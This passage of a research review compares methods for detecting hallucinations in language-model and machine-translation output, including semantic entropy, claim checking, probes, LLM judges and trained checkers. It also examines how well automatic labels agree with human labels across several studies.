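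Suppose a translation drops a clause but gets everything else right. The two probabilities might be 0.95 and 0.10, for a score of about 0.10. The two-way score thus picks up omissions as well as hallucinations, and Dale and colleagues found that it flagged a large proportion of incomplete translations. This is useful for finding any bad translation, but those flags would be false alarms in a study that doesn't count omissions as hallucinations. Entailment scores also need a separate threshold for each dataset, according to *Teaching Language Models to Check Grounded Claim Factuality with Human Test-Taking Strategies*.

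A question-answering check compares the output with the source one detail at a time. One model reads the output and writes questions that the output answers, such as "When does the library close on Fridays?" Another model answers the same questions from the source alone. The score is the share of questions on which the two answers match. A mismatch shows which detail is wrong, but the check misses any error that no question covers.

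The comparison that takes the least computation uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The detector computes how similar the output's embedding is to the source's and flags the output if the similarity is low. This can catch a translation about a hotel when the source is about ticket prices. It is poor at catching a wrong closing time, because two sentences that differ in one digit have nearly the same embedding. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) reports a false-positive rate of 0% for embedding-based detection on one collection and 100% on HaluEval, a collection of ChatGPT outputs. In HaluEval, 87% of hallucinations were subtle rewordings or plausible inferences, and their scores overlapped so much with those of sound outputs that no threshold could separate them.

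Methods that compare an answer with a source test faithfulness to that source rather than factual correctness, so they cannot catch errors in the source itself. If a library notice gives the wrong time, an answer that repeats it will pass.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

A long answer may contain dozens of statements, and a single score for the whole text doesn't show which of them are wrong. FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, splits an answer into short factual claims, looks up evidence for each in a trusted source, and computes

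score = number of supported claims / number of claims

Suppose a model writes a biography with 20 claims, 19 of which are true and supported. The biography's claim score is 95%, but under a whole-answer label it counts as hallucinated because one claim is false. If the model made one such error in every 20-claim biography, its average claim score would be 95% and its hallucination rate would be 100%.

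If each claim independently had a 5% chance of being false, about 36% of 20-claim biographies would contain no errors. Two studies of the same model could then correctly report different hallucination rates, 5% of claims or 64% of answers. The claim score also rises when a model adds easy facts. Adding 20 true claims to a 20-claim biography with one error would raise its score from 95% to 97.5% without removing the error.

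Later systems have mainly changed how the search works. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares its own system with FActScore and four successors: SAFE, VeriScore, FIRE and VeriFastScore.

| System | How it checks an answer | Average searches per answer |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore (2023) | Checks each claim separately against a knowledge source | 36 |
| SAFE (2024) | Has a language model split the answer, then checks each claim by web search | 107 |
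| VeriScore (2024) | Leaves out opinions and other statements that nobody could verify | 19 |
| FIRE (2025) | Keeps searching until it can decide a claim | 38 |
| VeriFastScore (2025) | Searches sentence by sentence, then extracts and checks the claims in one step | 16 |
| EAVer (2026) | Groups related claims, searches only when its confidence is low, and reuses the evidence | 3 |

EAVer's savings did not reduce its accuracy. On a collection with human labels, it still accepted 36% of the unsupported claims as supported, but FActScore accepted 47%.

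Splitting an answer into claims can introduce errors. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes claims that are too small to be worth checking and claims whose meaning has drifted from the original sentence. For example, "The library closed early because of a power cut" might become "The library closed early" and "There was a power cut." This loses the causal link, so both claims could be true even if the library had closed early for a staff party, and no later step would reveal the mistake.

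ElementCheck therefore starts from whole sentences. It graphs the pairs of entities that a sentence explicitly connects. If the graph is in one piece and no two entities are more than three links apart, the system checks the sentence as it stands. Otherwise it checks each connection, with the full sentence still available, and runs a new search for any that remain uncertain. Across five underlying language models, ElementCheck had the best average results of the methods that Wang and colleagues compared.

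Checking claims separately still can't catch true statements that together mislead. It also can't catch a false claim that the evidence repeats, which is a particular risk when the evidence comes from an open web search.

### Using the model's own probabilities

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and it assigns a probability to each token it might produce next. Guerreiro and colleagues reasoned that a translation system would assign lower probabilities to its output when it hallucinated. Their detector averages the logarithms of those probabilities:

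score = (1/L) × Σ log P(yₖ | y₁ … yₖ₋₁, x)

Here x is the input, yₖ is the k-th token of the output, and the sum runs over all L tokens. The score is 0 if every token had a probability of 1, and becomes more negative as the probabilities fall. Suppose a model answers the question about the library in three tokens.

| Answer | Token probabilities | Sum of natural logs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| closes at six | 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 | −0.69 | −0.23 |
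| closes at eight | 0.8, 0.9, 0.1 | −2.63 | −0.88 |

A threshold of −0.5 would flag only the wrong answer. Dividing by L is called length normalization. Without it, long answers would nearly always look worse than short ones, because each extra token adds another negative number. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) reports that length normalization has had some practical success but has little theoretical justification.

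Averaging can also hide a single doubtful word. If a 30-token answer contains the token "eight" with a probability of 0.1, and the other 29 tokens each have a probability of 0.9, the answer's score is −0.18, which is better than the score of the correct three-token answer.

A low probability may reflect the many good ways to phrase an answer rather than uncertainty about facts. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) warns that uncertainty about style or sentence structure can cause false alarms, especially near the start of an answer. The P(True) method partly avoids this problem by asking the model whether its proposed answer, often shown beside several alternatives, is true. The score is the probability the model assigns to the reply "True".

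All of these methods fail when a model gives a false answer a high probability. If its training data repeated a misconception many times, the misconception may be the most probable answer, and its scores will look as good as those for a well-known fact.

### Measuring disagreement among repeated answers

Language models usually choose tokens with some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. In 2022, Guerreiro and colleagues used related variation between outputs to look for hallucinations in translation. They translated each sentence ten more times, with parts of the network randomly switched off, and measured how similar the new translations were to the first translation. But their measure mostly compared wording, so two good translations that were phrased differently could look inconsistent.

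Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues developed for language models, compares meanings instead. It works in three steps:

1. The model answers the same question several times, usually ten.
2. An entailment model or an LLM compares the answers. Two answers go into the same group if each entails the other in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" belong together.
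3. The detector estimates the probability pᵢ of each group and computes SE = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

The standard version estimates each pᵢ from the token probabilities. A simpler version uses the share of answers in each group, and it performed about as well in the original tests. If ten answers fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1, the simpler version gives

SE = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90 nats

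Entropy is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. The maximum for ten answers is about 2.30 nats, when every answer has a different meaning. The entropy is 0 if all ten have the same meaning, even if they are all wrong.

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For instance, when asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes gave the correct protein variant and sometimes a similar but incorrect one.

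Researchers tested semantic entropy on six models and five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, biology and medicine, web searches, and arithmetic word problems. They withheld the background passages that came with some questions because the models made too few mistakes when given the passages. Each detector predicted whether an answer would be wrong when checked against a reference. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for ordinary entropy over the wording, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's hidden states.

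They also adapted the method to longer text. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people, and the researchers split the biographies into 150 claims, which they labelled by hand. For each claim, a language model wrote questions to which the claim could be the answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. Claims with high average entropy were more likely to be false, and the method had a higher AUC than P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true.

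Semantic entropy can raise false alarms when it groups answers too strictly. In one example, some answers gave the launch date of a television service as 1998 and others as 1 October 1998. The detector treated these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer.

A more serious problem is that a model can repeat the same mistake every time. Farquhar acknowledged in an announcement from the University of Oxford (2024) that the method would not catch consistent mistakes. Later work suggests that such mistakes are common. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 extra answers to each question a model had got wrong, and called the error self-consistent if all the answers had the same meaning. As models became larger, other errors became much rarer, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

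Semantic entropy had an AUC between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on other errors. The low figures follow largely from the definition, since an error with 15 matching answers will have an entropy near 0. Detectors that don't use repeated answers also did worse on self-consistent errors, which is more informative. The AUC of P(True), for example, fell from 0.67–0.85 to 0.53–0.75.

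Newer models show a similar pattern. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on seven collections of questions and documents. Depending on the collection, between 39% and 99% of the questions that produced hallucinations had all their sampled answers in one group. For GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy had an AUC between 0.48 and 0.62.

Part of this weakness may come from Pawar and colleagues' decision to group answers by embedding similarity rather than entailment. Embedding similarity can put two answers together when they differ only in a name or a number. A variant that used the similarities directly, without grouping the answers, raised the AUC for GPT-5.4 from 0.49 to 0.75 on summaries of financial texts and from 0.50 to 0.77 on handwritten cheques. The poor results therefore don't show that the sampled answers lacked useful information.

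Disagreement can also be harmless. One of the questions was how many jurors sit in a criminal trial, and the accepted answers included 6, 7, 12 and 15 because the number depends on the jurisdiction. If a model gives a different correct number each time, its answers will have high semantic entropy.

Researchers have tried to fill the gap with other signals. *Semantic Energy* (2025) replaces the probabilities with logits, the raw scores from which a model computes them. In cases where semantic entropy was low, this improved AUC by more than 13% on average. Pawar and colleagues combined disagreement with token probabilities, which can reveal uncertainty about a single word. In one case, a model gave the right day and month but wrote 2021 instead of 2022. Their classifier was best or tied for best in 11 of 26 comparisons, but it needs labelled examples from the intended task. It is also unlikely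 to catch an error that a model repeats every time with high probability.

The terminology has become confusing. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses "confabulation" for errors that persist when the question is reworded, which is nearly the opposite of how Farquhar and colleagues use the word. It finds that these persistent errors are harder to detect from a model's uncertainty, which agrees with Tan and colleagues' results.

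### Looking inside the model

A translation system generates each token from the source sentence and the part of the translation it has already written. If the source contributes very little, the translation may be detached from it. Dale and colleagues measured the source's contribution with ALTI+, which breaks down each layer's calculation into contributions from individual tokens. They added up the contributions of all source tokens to each output token, then averaged the totals over the translation. A low average suggests a hallucination.

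Average source contribution was good at identifying translations unrelated to the source, but less so when only part of a translation was detached, probably because the average includes the parts that do follow the source. Researchers have also used source contribution to study toxic translations. The measure can't catch errors made while relying heavily on the source, which may be the case when a system translates "Michael" as "Jerry".

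Probes use a model's hidden states, which are the lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer. To build a probe, a developer collects outputs labeled as hallucinated or not, records the model's hidden states for them, and trains a small classifier to predict the labels from those states. The probe then estimates the probability that a new output is hallucinated.

Many probes read the hidden state at only one position, such as the last token. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (Fujikawa and Sato, 2026) instead turns each token's hidden state into 256 features and keeps the highest value each feature reaches anywhere in the answer. A linear classifier combines those values into one score. A strong sign at a single token therefore still affects the score, whereas averaging would dilute it.

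On answers of up to 1,024 tokens, this probe had an AUC of 0.79 to 0.86, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for two probes that read one position. Once the hidden states were available, it could also score thousands of short answers per second, while a method that required repeated sampling scored less than one. However, the labels came from GPT-5 mini, which labelled the long answers without any references. The AUCs for long answers therefore measure how well the probe predicts GPT-5 mini's labels, which may differ from those of a careful human checker.

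A probe is much more useful if it works on text unlike its training data. Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) tested this in *CrossHallu* with 772 questions in English and Arabic. For each of six models, they trained a probe in one language and tested it in both. Their probes used changes in the hidden states between layers, along with attention patterns and token probabilities. GPT-4o supplied the labels. The table gives the AUCs.

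| Model | Arabic test, trained on Arabic | Arabic test, trained on English | English test, trained on English | English test, trained on Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Aya | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Ministral | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| ALLaM | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| SILMA | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.44 |

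When the language changed, the probe for Phi-4-mini performed almost as well as before, while the one for SILMA did worse than guessing. Alansari and colleagues suggest that transfer works better when a model represents the two languages in similar ways. They also rescaled the probe's inputs separately for each language, using the test answers themselves, so anyone copying the method would need a batch of answers in the new language, labeled or not.

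Moving probes between two Arabic question sets usually hurt their performance less. For four of the six models, probes trained on the translated questions did better on the second set, HalluScore, than probes trained on HalluScore itself. Moving in the other direction lowered the AUC for every model, but only ALLaM's fell by more than 0.08.

Other tests of transfer give mixed results. Tan and colleagues trained probes on either trivia or science questions and tested them on the other. The AUC was 0.86 to 0.92 for errors that varied between samples, but only 0.69 to 0.79 for errors that were consistent across samples. Dubanowska and colleagues found that five detectors based on internal activations performed close to chance on a new collection of data. A good result on one pair of datasets is therefore weak evidence that a probe will work on a third dataset.

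Probes also depend on the error leaving a trace in the hidden states. If a model has learned a falsehood as fact, its hidden states may closely resemble those for a true statement. One remedy is to have a different model read the answer and train a second probe on that model's hidden states. This helped in Tan and colleagues' tests, probably because different models often make different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same errors as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B's errors were self-consistent.

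### LLM judges and trained checkers

An LLM judge receives written instructions, the output and usually a source, and returns a label, a score or a list of errors. It needs no special training, so a developer can change what counts as a hallucination by rewriting the instructions. Judges can also work across languages. *Machine Translation Hallucination Detection for Low and High Resource Languages* (Benkirane, Gongas et al., 2024) found that general-purpose models could match or beat a detector built for translation, although the advantage was much smaller for languages with little training data.

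Language models used as judges don't always follow their instructions. Peisakhovsky and colleagues asked four large models to describe every part of a text that its source did not support, and the best had an F1 of only 0.67. The models often flagged details that the text had left out, even though they had been told to check only what the text contained. They also had trouble flagging true statements that the source didn't mention, because those statements matched what the models had learned in training.

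A judge without a source has to rely entirely on what it learned in training. Zheng and colleagues tested six models as claim checkers without search. On the collection with human labels, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 42% of unsupported claims as supported, and the much smaller Qwen3-8B accepted 90%. On another collection, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 69%. If a judge has learned the same falsehood as the model it is judging, it cannot detect the error, however clear its instructions are.

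Trained checkers cost much less and do a narrower job, which is to decide whether a given document supports a claim. MiniCheck, one of the best known, was trained on examples of supported and unsupported claims written by a larger language model. This training is why it can be much smaller than a general-purpose judge.

The usual test for checkers is LLM-AggreFact, which combines 11 collections of human-labeled claims. *HalluGuard* (2025) lists an average balanced accuracy of 77.4% for the 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck, 77.6% for the general-purpose model Qwen3-32B and 75.9% for GPT-4o. *FaithLens* (2025) describes a newer 8-billion-parameter checker that cost $0.10 to run in a test where GPT-5.2 cost $15.30.

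Small differences in score on this benchmark mean little. *FaithLens* cites a finding that 9.1% of examples in LLM-AggreFact and a related collection were ambiguous and 6.6% were mislabeled, and it uses a cleaned version for this reason. The average score also hides large differences between tasks. *GauntletScore* (November 2026), a checker that matches the best published systems on LLM-AggreFact, notes that the best score on full-length CNN news articles is 76.45. The six systems with the highest overall averages score 63.9 to 67.8 on those articles. A developer who needs to check news summaries could therefore choose the wrong system by relying on the overall ranking.

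Trained checkers also produce many of the hallucination rates that people quote for new models. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues) describes a public leaderboard that the company Vectara has run since 2023, originally with its own trained checker, HHEM. According to *GauntletScore*, in October 2026 the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had rates of 6.5% to 19.2% on Vectara's leaderboard, while GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had a rate of 5.6%. Newer models evidently still add unsupported claims when given the source, but the exact rates depend on the checker's errors as well as the models'.

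A trained checker, like any method that compares text with a source, will pass a false claim if the source supports it. It can also learn mistakes from the model that generated its training examples.

### What each kind of detector needs

The choice of detector often depends on what a developer has access to.

| Detector | Source or other evidence | Access to the model that wrote the output | Repeated sampling |
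|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment, question-answering or embedding comparison | Source | None | No |
| Claim-by-claim checking | Source, reference collection or search results | None | No |
| Average token log-probability | None beyond the original input | Token probabilities | No |
| Semantic entropy | None | Ability to ask again; token probabilities are optional | Yes, usually about ten answers |
| Source contribution | The sentence being translated | Full internal calculations | No |
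| Probe | None in use, but labelled examples for training | Hidden states | No |
| LLM judge | Source for faithfulness; optional for factual correctness | None | No |
| Trained checker | Source | None | No |

Access can also be partial. Some companies let customers see the probabilities of several candidate tokens at each step, but GPT-5.4 returned only one candidate when Pawar and colleagues tested it. On questions about finance and law, using three candidates instead of one raised the AUC of one of their detectors from 0.62 to 0.72. A developer who can see only the finished text can still use semantic entropy by paying for extra answers, or send the text to a separate judge or checker.

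## How well do hallucination detectors match human labels?

A hallucination detector's measured accuracy depends on the labels researchers compare it with. Many researchers label answers with a similarity formula or a language model instead of using human labels. When people have checked these automatic labels, agreement has ranged from almost none to about as good as agreement between two people. The most detailed tests of detectors against human labels come from translation. In those tests, the translation system's own token probabilities detected hallucinations well, but some detectors that had worked for one pair of languages failed on others.

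### How researchers usually label answers

Researchers use the reference answers that come with a question set to decide which of a model's answers are wrong. Detectors such as semantic entropy don't use these references. Valjakka and colleagues reviewed the labelling rules in five detector studies. Four labelled an answer by its similarity to the reference, mostly with ROUGE-L, which measures shared wording. In the fifth, Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 decide whether each sentence-length answer meant the same as the reference.

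ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, then compares its length with that of each text. If the reference is a single word and an answer of n words contains it, the usual score is 2/(n + 1). For example, a question might ask which city the River Yarra flows through, with "Melbourne" as the reference and a threshold of 0.3.

| Answer | Words | ROUGE-L | Label |
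|---|---|---|---|
| Melbourne | 1 | 1.00 | Sound |
| The River Yarra flows through Melbourne | 6 | 0.29 | Hallucinated |
| Sydney | 1 | 0 | Hallucinated |

The correct sentence gets the same label as the wrong city, simply because it has six words.

### Seven LLM judges and 900 answers

Valjakka and colleagues compared several kinds of automatic label with human labels. They drew 300 questions in nearly equal numbers from TriviaQA (factual trivia), HotpotQA (questions that require several facts at once) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Three small models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B) each answered all 300.

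One annotator labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness, checking the reference first, then Wikipedia or a web search when the reference didn't settle a claim. The annotator marked 401 answers as hallucinated. The rate was 72% on HotpotQA and about 30% on each of the other sets. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of the answers and agreed with the first on 271 (kappa 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.88).

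Seven LLM judges then labelled the 900 answers. One set of instructions applied the faithfulness criterion and required the judge to ignore outside knowledge. Another applied the factual-correctness criterion, which accepts true details that are missing from the reference. Adding rules for unusual cases to the instructions brought no consistent improvement. The table shows each judge's lowest and highest kappa with the main annotator across the three answering models.

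| Judge | Faithfulness instructions | Factual-correctness instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.02–0.31 | 0.62–0.78 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.19–0.53 | 0.63–0.77 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.39–0.59 | 0.60–0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.69–0.74 | 0.71–0.76 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.38–0.57 | 0.50–0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.21–0.38 | 0.43–0.61 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.23–0.37 | 0.22–0.47 |

With the faithfulness instructions, most of the errors were false alarms. GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of Mistral-7B's 147 sound answers and all of the hallucinated ones, so it flagged all but three answers. With the factual-correctness instructions, it raised 40 false alarms and missed 17 hallucinated answers on the same set.

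More capable judges did not necessarily agree more with the human labels. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 were the two strongest judges, but with the faithfulness instructions, GPT-5.4 agreed with the annotator least and Claude Opus 4.7 agreed most. GPT-5.4 may have applied the instructions more literally. Its false alarms are errors only by the factual-correctness criterion, and many could be right by the faithfulness criterion it was given. Valjakka and colleagues did not collect human faithfulness labels, so their experiment can't show which of the two judges followed those instructions better.

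Llama-3-8B had a different problem, missing 260 of the 401 hallucinated answers when given the factual-correctness instructions. Like the other six judges, it had passed a test of six simple cases, including a correct answer with a true extra detail, so it could apply the rules to easy examples but not reliably to real answers.

### Why the judges flagged sound answers

The two sets of instructions differed in format as well as criterion, because only the factual-correctness set included a decision tree. To separate the effects of format and criterion, Valjakka and colleagues wrote a short factual-correctness set and a faithfulness set with a decision tree. GPT-5-mini labelled all 900 answers under each of the four sets.

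| Criterion | Short instructions | Instructions with a decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Kappa 0.41; flagged 53% of sound answers | Kappa 0.30; flagged 64% of sound answers |
| Factual correctness | Kappa 0.71; flagged 12% of sound answers | Kappa 0.74; flagged 11% of sound answers |

The results depended mostly on whether the criterion was factual correctness or faithfulness. Adding a decision tree barely helped under factual correctness, and it increased false alarms under faithfulness.

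An entailment model did even worse than the judges. It treated the reference as the source and flagged any answer with less than a 50% probability of following from it. It flagged 468 of the 499 sound answers and missed only 6 of the hallucinated ones, and its kappa was no higher than 0.05 for any answering model. Strict entailment would be expected to produce this result, since a one-word reference such as "Melbourne" does not entail that the Yarra flows through the city. Lowering the threshold to 0.01, the best value on these same answers, raised kappa only to between 0.22 and 0.40. The result is weak evidence of how well entailment models check a summary against a full article, where the source contains much more of the information needed to support the output.

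Once its threshold had been tuned to human labels, ROUGE-L mostly erred in the other direction, missing 195 hallucinated answers and flagging 63 sound ones. The thresholds were chosen on separate answers. ROUGE-L's kappas were 0.35 to 0.47. BERTScore, which compares word embeddings instead of exact words, had kappas of 0.32 to 0.49.

Valjakka and colleagues also tested directly whether extra detail caused the false alarms. They took 140 answers that both annotators had labelled sound and had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, cut each one to its core answer without adding or rewording anything. People checked the shortened answers and rejected two, which left 138 pairs of original and shortened answers. The average length fell from 48 words to 16.

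GPT-5-mini then labelled both versions under the faithfulness instructions. It flagged 73 of the original answers, or 53%, but only 32 of the shortened ones, or 23%. One of the answers it stopped flagging had correctly named Jimmy Carter as the former president known for supporting Habitat for Humanity, then described his involvement at length. Extra detail therefore explains more than half of these false alarms, but GPT-5-mini flagged 28 answers in both versions.

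### Agreement falls on longer answers

Of the 900 answers, 258 stopped mid-text at the length limit, most of them on TruthfulQA. The judges agreed with the main annotator much less on these answers than on the complete ones. The table gives kappas for both groups, with the LLM judges using the factual-correctness instructions. The second annotator's figures come from the 300 answers that both annotators labelled.

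| Labeler | Complete answers | Cut-off answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Second human annotator | 0.83 | 0.75 |

On complete answers, the best judges agreed with the main annotator almost as often as a second person did, but they did worse on longer answers. The same three judges disagreed with the main annotator on 4% to 5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, and on 18% to 19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. A longer answer usually makes more claims, and a judge or an annotator can mislabel it by missing a single false claim. A good result on one-line trivia answers is therefore weak evidence that a judge can label a page of text.

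Some of these disagreements are probably the annotator's mistakes. Valjakka and colleagues used one person's labels for all the main comparisons and did not have the two annotators resolve their differences. They allowed annotators to use AI tools to help check facts, though not as the sole basis for a label, which could have brought the human labels slightly closer to the judges'. The factual-correctness instructions closely followed the annotators' rules, so high agreement shows that people and judges applied the same definition but doesn't show that the definition suits every purpose. All the questions were in English and had short references.

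They advise people who build question-answering benchmarks to state which criterion the labels follow, to tell judges that an answer can include details missing from the reference without contradicting it, and to check automatic labels on a small human-labelled sample. The people labelling that sample must use the intended criterion, because two raters who both penalize every unsupported detail could agree perfectly and still mislabel many true answers.

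### How wrong labels change a detector's score

Wrong labels can make a good detector look mediocre. Let a be the share of "hallucinated" labels that are right, and b the share of "sound" labels that are right. If the label errors are unrelated to the detector's scores, then

measured AUC = 0.5 + (true AUC − 0.5) × (a + b − 1)

With the short faithfulness instructions, 59% of GPT-5-mini's "hallucinated" labels and 95% of its "sound" labels matched the annotator's. If a detector with a true AUC of 0.90 were scored against labels of that quality, its AUC would appear to be 0.72. With the factual-correctness instructions and a decision tree, 86% of the "hallucinated" labels and 88% of the "sound" labels matched, and the same detector's AUC would appear to be 0.80.

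Label errors that are correlated with a detector's scores can make a bad detector look good. Suppose a model gives 100 correct answers, half one word long and half twenty words long. With one-word references and a threshold of 0.3, ROUGE-L would label all the long answers as hallucinated. A detector that only counted words would then have a perfect AUC of 1, even though none of the answers were hallucinated.

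Automatic metrics that match human judgement poorly can overstate progress or rank detectors wrongly, according to Valjakka and colleagues, who cite *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak et al., 2025) and *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni et al., 2025). A small gain in AUC against word-overlap labels is therefore not good evidence that a new detector finds more hallucinations.

### Validating a judge on one dataset and using it on another

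Researchers who train a detector on a language model's labels sometimes check those labels first. Fujikawa and Sato used GPT-5-mini to label the answers for their max-pooling probe, and compared its labels with human labels on 1,853 items from TruthfulQA. The labels agreed on 95.3% of the items. GPT-5-mini missed only 4 of the 873 answers that people had marked incorrect, but it marked as incorrect 83 of the 980 that people had marked correct. Many of these 83 were hedged or incompletely phrased.

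The 95.3% agreement rate excludes some difficult cases. Fujikawa and Sato started with 2,000 items and discarded 147 that GPT-5-mini first labeled hallucinated but then labeled correct when prompted again without the reference. If all 147 counted as disagreements, agreement would be 88%.

Their counts give a kappa of about 0.91. In Valjakka and colleagues' experiment, the same judge had kappas of only 0.48 to 0.66 on the same question set, TruthfulQA, even with the factual-correctness instructions. Both the instructions and the answers differed between the two studies. Valjakka and colleagues kept every item, and nearly two thirds of their TruthfulQA answers were long enough to be cut off.

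The gap could be even wider for the long answers to prompts from the LongFact set, which GPT-5-mini labelled without references. Fujikawa and Sato acknowledge that the TruthfulQA result does not show that these labels are accurate.

There are reasons to doubt GPT-5-mini's labels. It labelled only 75 of 1,471 test answers from Llama-3.3-70B (5%) as hallucinated, although the answers averaged about 980 tokens. It had labelled 73% of Llama's answers as hallucinated when the prompt did not specify a length and structure, and 15% when the prompt asked for about 180 words in three numbered parts. The change in prompt may have led Llama to make safer claims, as Fujikawa and Sato suggest, or GPT-5-mini may have overlooked more errors. Only human labels could distinguish between these explanations.

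Asking the judge twice doesn't guarantee correct labels either. The second check removed 1% to 7% of LongFact answers, compared with 18% to 25% on SQuAD, a set of questions with references. Fujikawa and Sato attribute the lower figure to both LongFact checks relying on the same internal knowledge. If that knowledge is wrong, the judge will probably approve the same false answer both times.

### Finding 294 hallucinations in 1.3 million translations

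In 2022, translation researchers faced a different problem. Hallucinations were too rare to find by reading a random sample. Guerreiro and colleagues trained a German-to-English system on two thirds of a collection of 5.8 million sentence pairs and had it translate the rest. After they removed noisy pairs, about 1.3 million translations remained. Earlier studies had reported hallucination rates of 0.2% to 2%, and Guerreiro's team expected a rate near the bottom of that range. At 0.2%, a random sample of 3,415 translations would contain about seven hallucinations.

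They therefore used the detectors to select translations for labelling. For each detector, they took the 250 translations with the worst scores and another 250 at random from roughly the worst 0.4%, or about 5,000 translations. Professional translators labelled the resulting 3,415 translations and found 294 hallucinations. 60% of the translations were correct, even though they had been selected for their poor scores.

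Most of the detectors flagged the same number of translations, so none gained an advantage from a threshold tuned to the human labels.

| Detector | What it looks for | How it did |
|---|---|---|
| Average token log-probability | Low confidence in the translation | Best of the methods that need no reference translation |
| Variation among repeated translations | Unstable output | Found a good share of the hallucinations |
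| COMET | Low quality, judged with a reference translation | About as good as log-probability |
| COMET-QE | Low quality, judged from the source alone | Found fewer than half as many hallucinations as COMET |
| Repeated phrases | Phrases that recur more often than in the source | Found 32 of 86 oscillatory hallucinations, with no false alarms |
| Repeated translations | The same output for different source sentences | Flagged 10 hallucinations and 37 other translations |
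| Attention to the end marker | A system that ignores the source's words | Almost everything it flagged was correct |

Log-probability surprisingly outperformed several methods designed specifically to catch hallucinations, even though it is a by-product of translating and needs no extra model.

Just as surprisingly, COMET-QE missed nearly all the fully detached hallucinations, such as a fluent sentence about friendly hotel staff in place of an instruction to open the windows. COMET-QE is a quality estimator, a model that predicts how good a translation is without a reference, and it was among the best available at the time. It found ordinary translation errors about as well as COMET did, and it also did well on oscillatory hallucinations. Guerreiro and colleagues suggest that it missed the detached ones because quality estimators are trained on too few very bad translations. Using COMET-QE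 to confirm the translations flagged by log-probability would have discarded nearly 80% of the hallucinations among them.

The same estimator, COMET-QE, was still useful for choosing among candidate translations. When it picked the best of ten new versions of each of 200 flagged translations, the share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%. It is evidently better at this than at detecting when a single fluent translation is unrelated to its source.

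A hallucination that every detector missed had almost no chance of being in the sample the translators labeled. The results therefore show which detectors found the most of the 294 known hallucinations, but they can't show each detector's recall across all 1.3 million translations.

### Rankings that did not hold in other languages

One language pair is also a narrow basis for choosing a detector. In HalOmi (2023), Dale and colleagues tested detectors in 18 translation directions. They paired English with five languages with plentiful training data (Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Spanish) and three with little (Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yoruba). They also tested Spanish with Yoruba, a pair the translation system had not been trained on.

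All the translations came from a small version of NLLB-200, Meta's multilingual translation system. Some source texts were clean, and others were noisy comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. Dale and colleagues chose some translations at random, gave suspicious ones a higher chance of selection, and added those with the worst detector scores. The random selection meant that the sample could include hallucinations the detectors missed.

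HalOmi grades hallucinations by severity, so it scores detectors with a version of AUC extended to several grades. The score is the share of pairs of translations with different grades that a detector puts in the right order. The best score for hallucinations was 0.89 in the high-resource directions and 0.79 in the low-resource ones. Scores dropped most in low-resource languages for methods that rely on a separate model, probably because those models were trained on little text in these languages. Entailment scoring did well in high-resource directions but fell almost to chance in low-resource ones.

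Studies of German-to-English translation had reported that source contribution, embedding similarity and a measure of unusual attention patterns all improved on log-probability. Across HalOmi's translation directions, log-probability was more consistent than any of them, and the attention measure was close to chance. A coding mistake is unlikely to explain the attention measure's poor result, because Dale and colleagues reproduced its good results on the original German–English data. The change of languages may not be the whole cause, because they also changed the translation system to NLLB-200, which directs a lot of attention to the end-of-sentence marker.

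BLASER 2.0-QE, a multilingual model trained to predict how similar two sentences are in meaning, was the best detector on average. It matched the best other methods in high-resource translation directions and beat them in low-resource ones. This shows that a separate model can detect hallucinations in low-resource languages if its training covers enough of them.

Log-probability had beaten source contribution at judging whole translations, but source contribution was better at finding individual hallucinated words, and combining the two was better still. A developer may therefore need a different detector for highlighting the invented part of a translation than for rejecting bad translations.

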